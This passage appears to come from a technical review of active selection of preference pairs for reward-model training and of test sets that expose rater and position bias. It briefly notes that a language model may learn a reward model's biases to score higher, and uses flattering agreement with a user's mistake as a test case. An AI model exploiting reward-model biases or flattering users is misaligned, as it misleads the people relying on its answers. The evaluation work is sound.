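Zhao and Jun tested a simple version of their selection rule on HH-RLHF, training a linear reward model on top of a fixed language model and adding 50 labels at a time. Averaged over 50 runs, the reward model was more accurate on held-out pairs with their rule than with random selection or four other rules. They then used the reward models to choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. The responses chosen by the model trained with their rule scored higher on two larger reward models, although some of the confidence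 intervals included zero.

Their theoretical guarantee covers a more elaborate version, which has raters judge all the selected pairs again at the end and fits the final reward model only to the new judgments. The new judgments are needed because the confidence formula is not valid for judgments that influenced the selection. This final step adds about as many judgments as the main adaptive rounds used. The HH-RLHF experiment could not include it because each pair in the dataset has one fixed label.

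Collecting judgments only on close calls can fail badly. In a simulation by Zhao and Jun, 40 of 100 pairs had small gaps and all depended on the same unfamiliar feature. A rule that always picked the pair with the smallest estimated gap used most of its judgments on these 40 pairs. Many easy pairs were left with wide confidence intervals because those judgments gave little information about the other features.

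The details of the rule matter in other studies too. In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) selected 50 of 3,000 candidate pairs in each round, favouring pairs that would affect the model differently from earlier ones. This gave higher average rewards than random selection with three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. With Llama-2, a rule based on gaps in implied reward did worse than random selection. That rule came from the same earlier work as the one in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. Lin and colleagues also trained two versions of one model on different material and found that the best preference dataset for one was the worst for the other.

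Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, selected prompts for which the strength of a reward model's preference between responses varied most. Training on the top half of the prompts in UltraFeedback gave a length-adjusted win rate of 36.2%, against 34.9% for a random half. With the dataset's original pairs and labels, training on the top 10% of prompts gave 34.3%, against 32.5% for the full dataset. The researchers call these labels human, but they come from an AI judge.

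Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the responses available to choose from. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, one model wrote all the candidates, so a random pair was relevant to that model and very large differences in quality were probably rare. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the 30 models ranged from weak to strong, so a selection rule could find much larger gaps in quality. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) fits this explanation. When a single model wrote six responses to each prompt, DPO did better in several cases with two random responses than with the best and the worst. Zhao and Jun worked with a fixed set of existing pairs and a simple reward model, whose uncertainty is easier to calculate than that of a full language model.

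A developer whose own model writes all the responses can reasonably start with random pairs. Active selection is more promising when responses come from models of very different quality or when each judgment requires an expert.

None of these studies measures whether choosing comparisons adaptively makes the learned rewards biased. They measure how much a model improves for a given number of labels, and most use labels from AI judges or reward models. In *ActiveDPO*, the same reward model supplied the labels and scored the results, so a language model that learned the reward model's biases would score higher. Selection can also add bias. Lin and colleagues had to normalise their selection measure because it otherwise depended on response length, which would have skewed the choice of comparisons.

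### Why ordinary held-out accuracy misses these errors

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out pairs by counting how often it gives the preferred response the higher reward. If those pairs come from the same collection process as the training data, they have the same flaws. If all raters overrate length, as in the earlier example, the test favours a reward model that shares their bias. On pairs of equally good answers, a model that always prefers the longer one gets 62% right, while one that is indifferent between them gets 50%.

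A random sample of the same data won't reveal missing comparisons either. If raters never compared old responses with new ones during training, the sample has no such pairs. If newer responses always appeared second, the order effect changes their labels in the same direction in both the training set and the sample.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the reward gaps. Wu used reward models trained on corrupted labels to choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Even the reward model trained on 50% wrong labels gave its choices higher scores as the number of responses grew, but the reward model trained on clean labels scored those choices no higher than random ones. A reward model's rising scores are therefore no evidence that the responses are improving.

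### A test set that can reveal collection bias

A useful test set needs pairs from a separate process:

1. Sample prompts from the intended use, and collect responses from the original language model, the current one and several versions in between.
2. Pair responses to the same prompt at random across versions, so that raters compare old responses with new ones.
3. Assign raters at random and show every pair in both orders. Record the rater, the order, the prompt and the date.
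4. Give some pairs to the same rater again after a delay, in the opposite order, and give many of the pairs to several raters.
5. Keep all these judgments out of training and out of the pair-selection rule.

The developer can then compare the reward model's accuracy on pairs of responses from the same model version with its accuracy on pairs from different versions. With 1,000 independent pairs of each kind and accuracy near 75%, the difference has a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Much lower accuracy on pairs from different versions would suggest that the links between old and new responses are too weak. Measuring accuracy separately for each group of raters shows whether the reward model matches one group's preferences more closely than another's.

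Predicted win rates should also match observed ones, averaged over both presentation orders and the intended mix of raters. If responses predicted to win 90% of the time win only 80%, the reward model's log-odds gap is 2.20 when it should be 1.39, and training against it will push the language model too strongly toward those responses. Held-out accuracy would be the same with either gap because both predict the same winner.

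For a reward model that reads two responses together, the developer should also swap their order in the input. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) does this with pairs of images and measures position bias as the difference in accuracy between the original and reversed orders. That measure works only if the better image appears more often in one position. If the better image comes first in half the pairs, a model that always picks the first image scores 50% in both orders, so the difference is zero. A safer test compares accuracy when the better item comes first with accuracy when it comes second, which in this example would be 100% and 0%.

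Random pairs are often easy, so the test set should also include an extra group of close pairs, with a record of each pair's probability of being selected. To estimate overall accuracy, the developer can weight the accuracy on each group by the share of random pairs that would fall into it.

To expose a bias that all raters share, the developer also needs pairs in which the better response is known without relying on raters' judgments. Examples are a correct answer paired with a longer version padded with repetition, or a correction of a user's mistake paired with a flattering response that agrees with it. The test set becomes outdated as training changes the language model's responses, so each round needs new responses, compared with some of the old ones.
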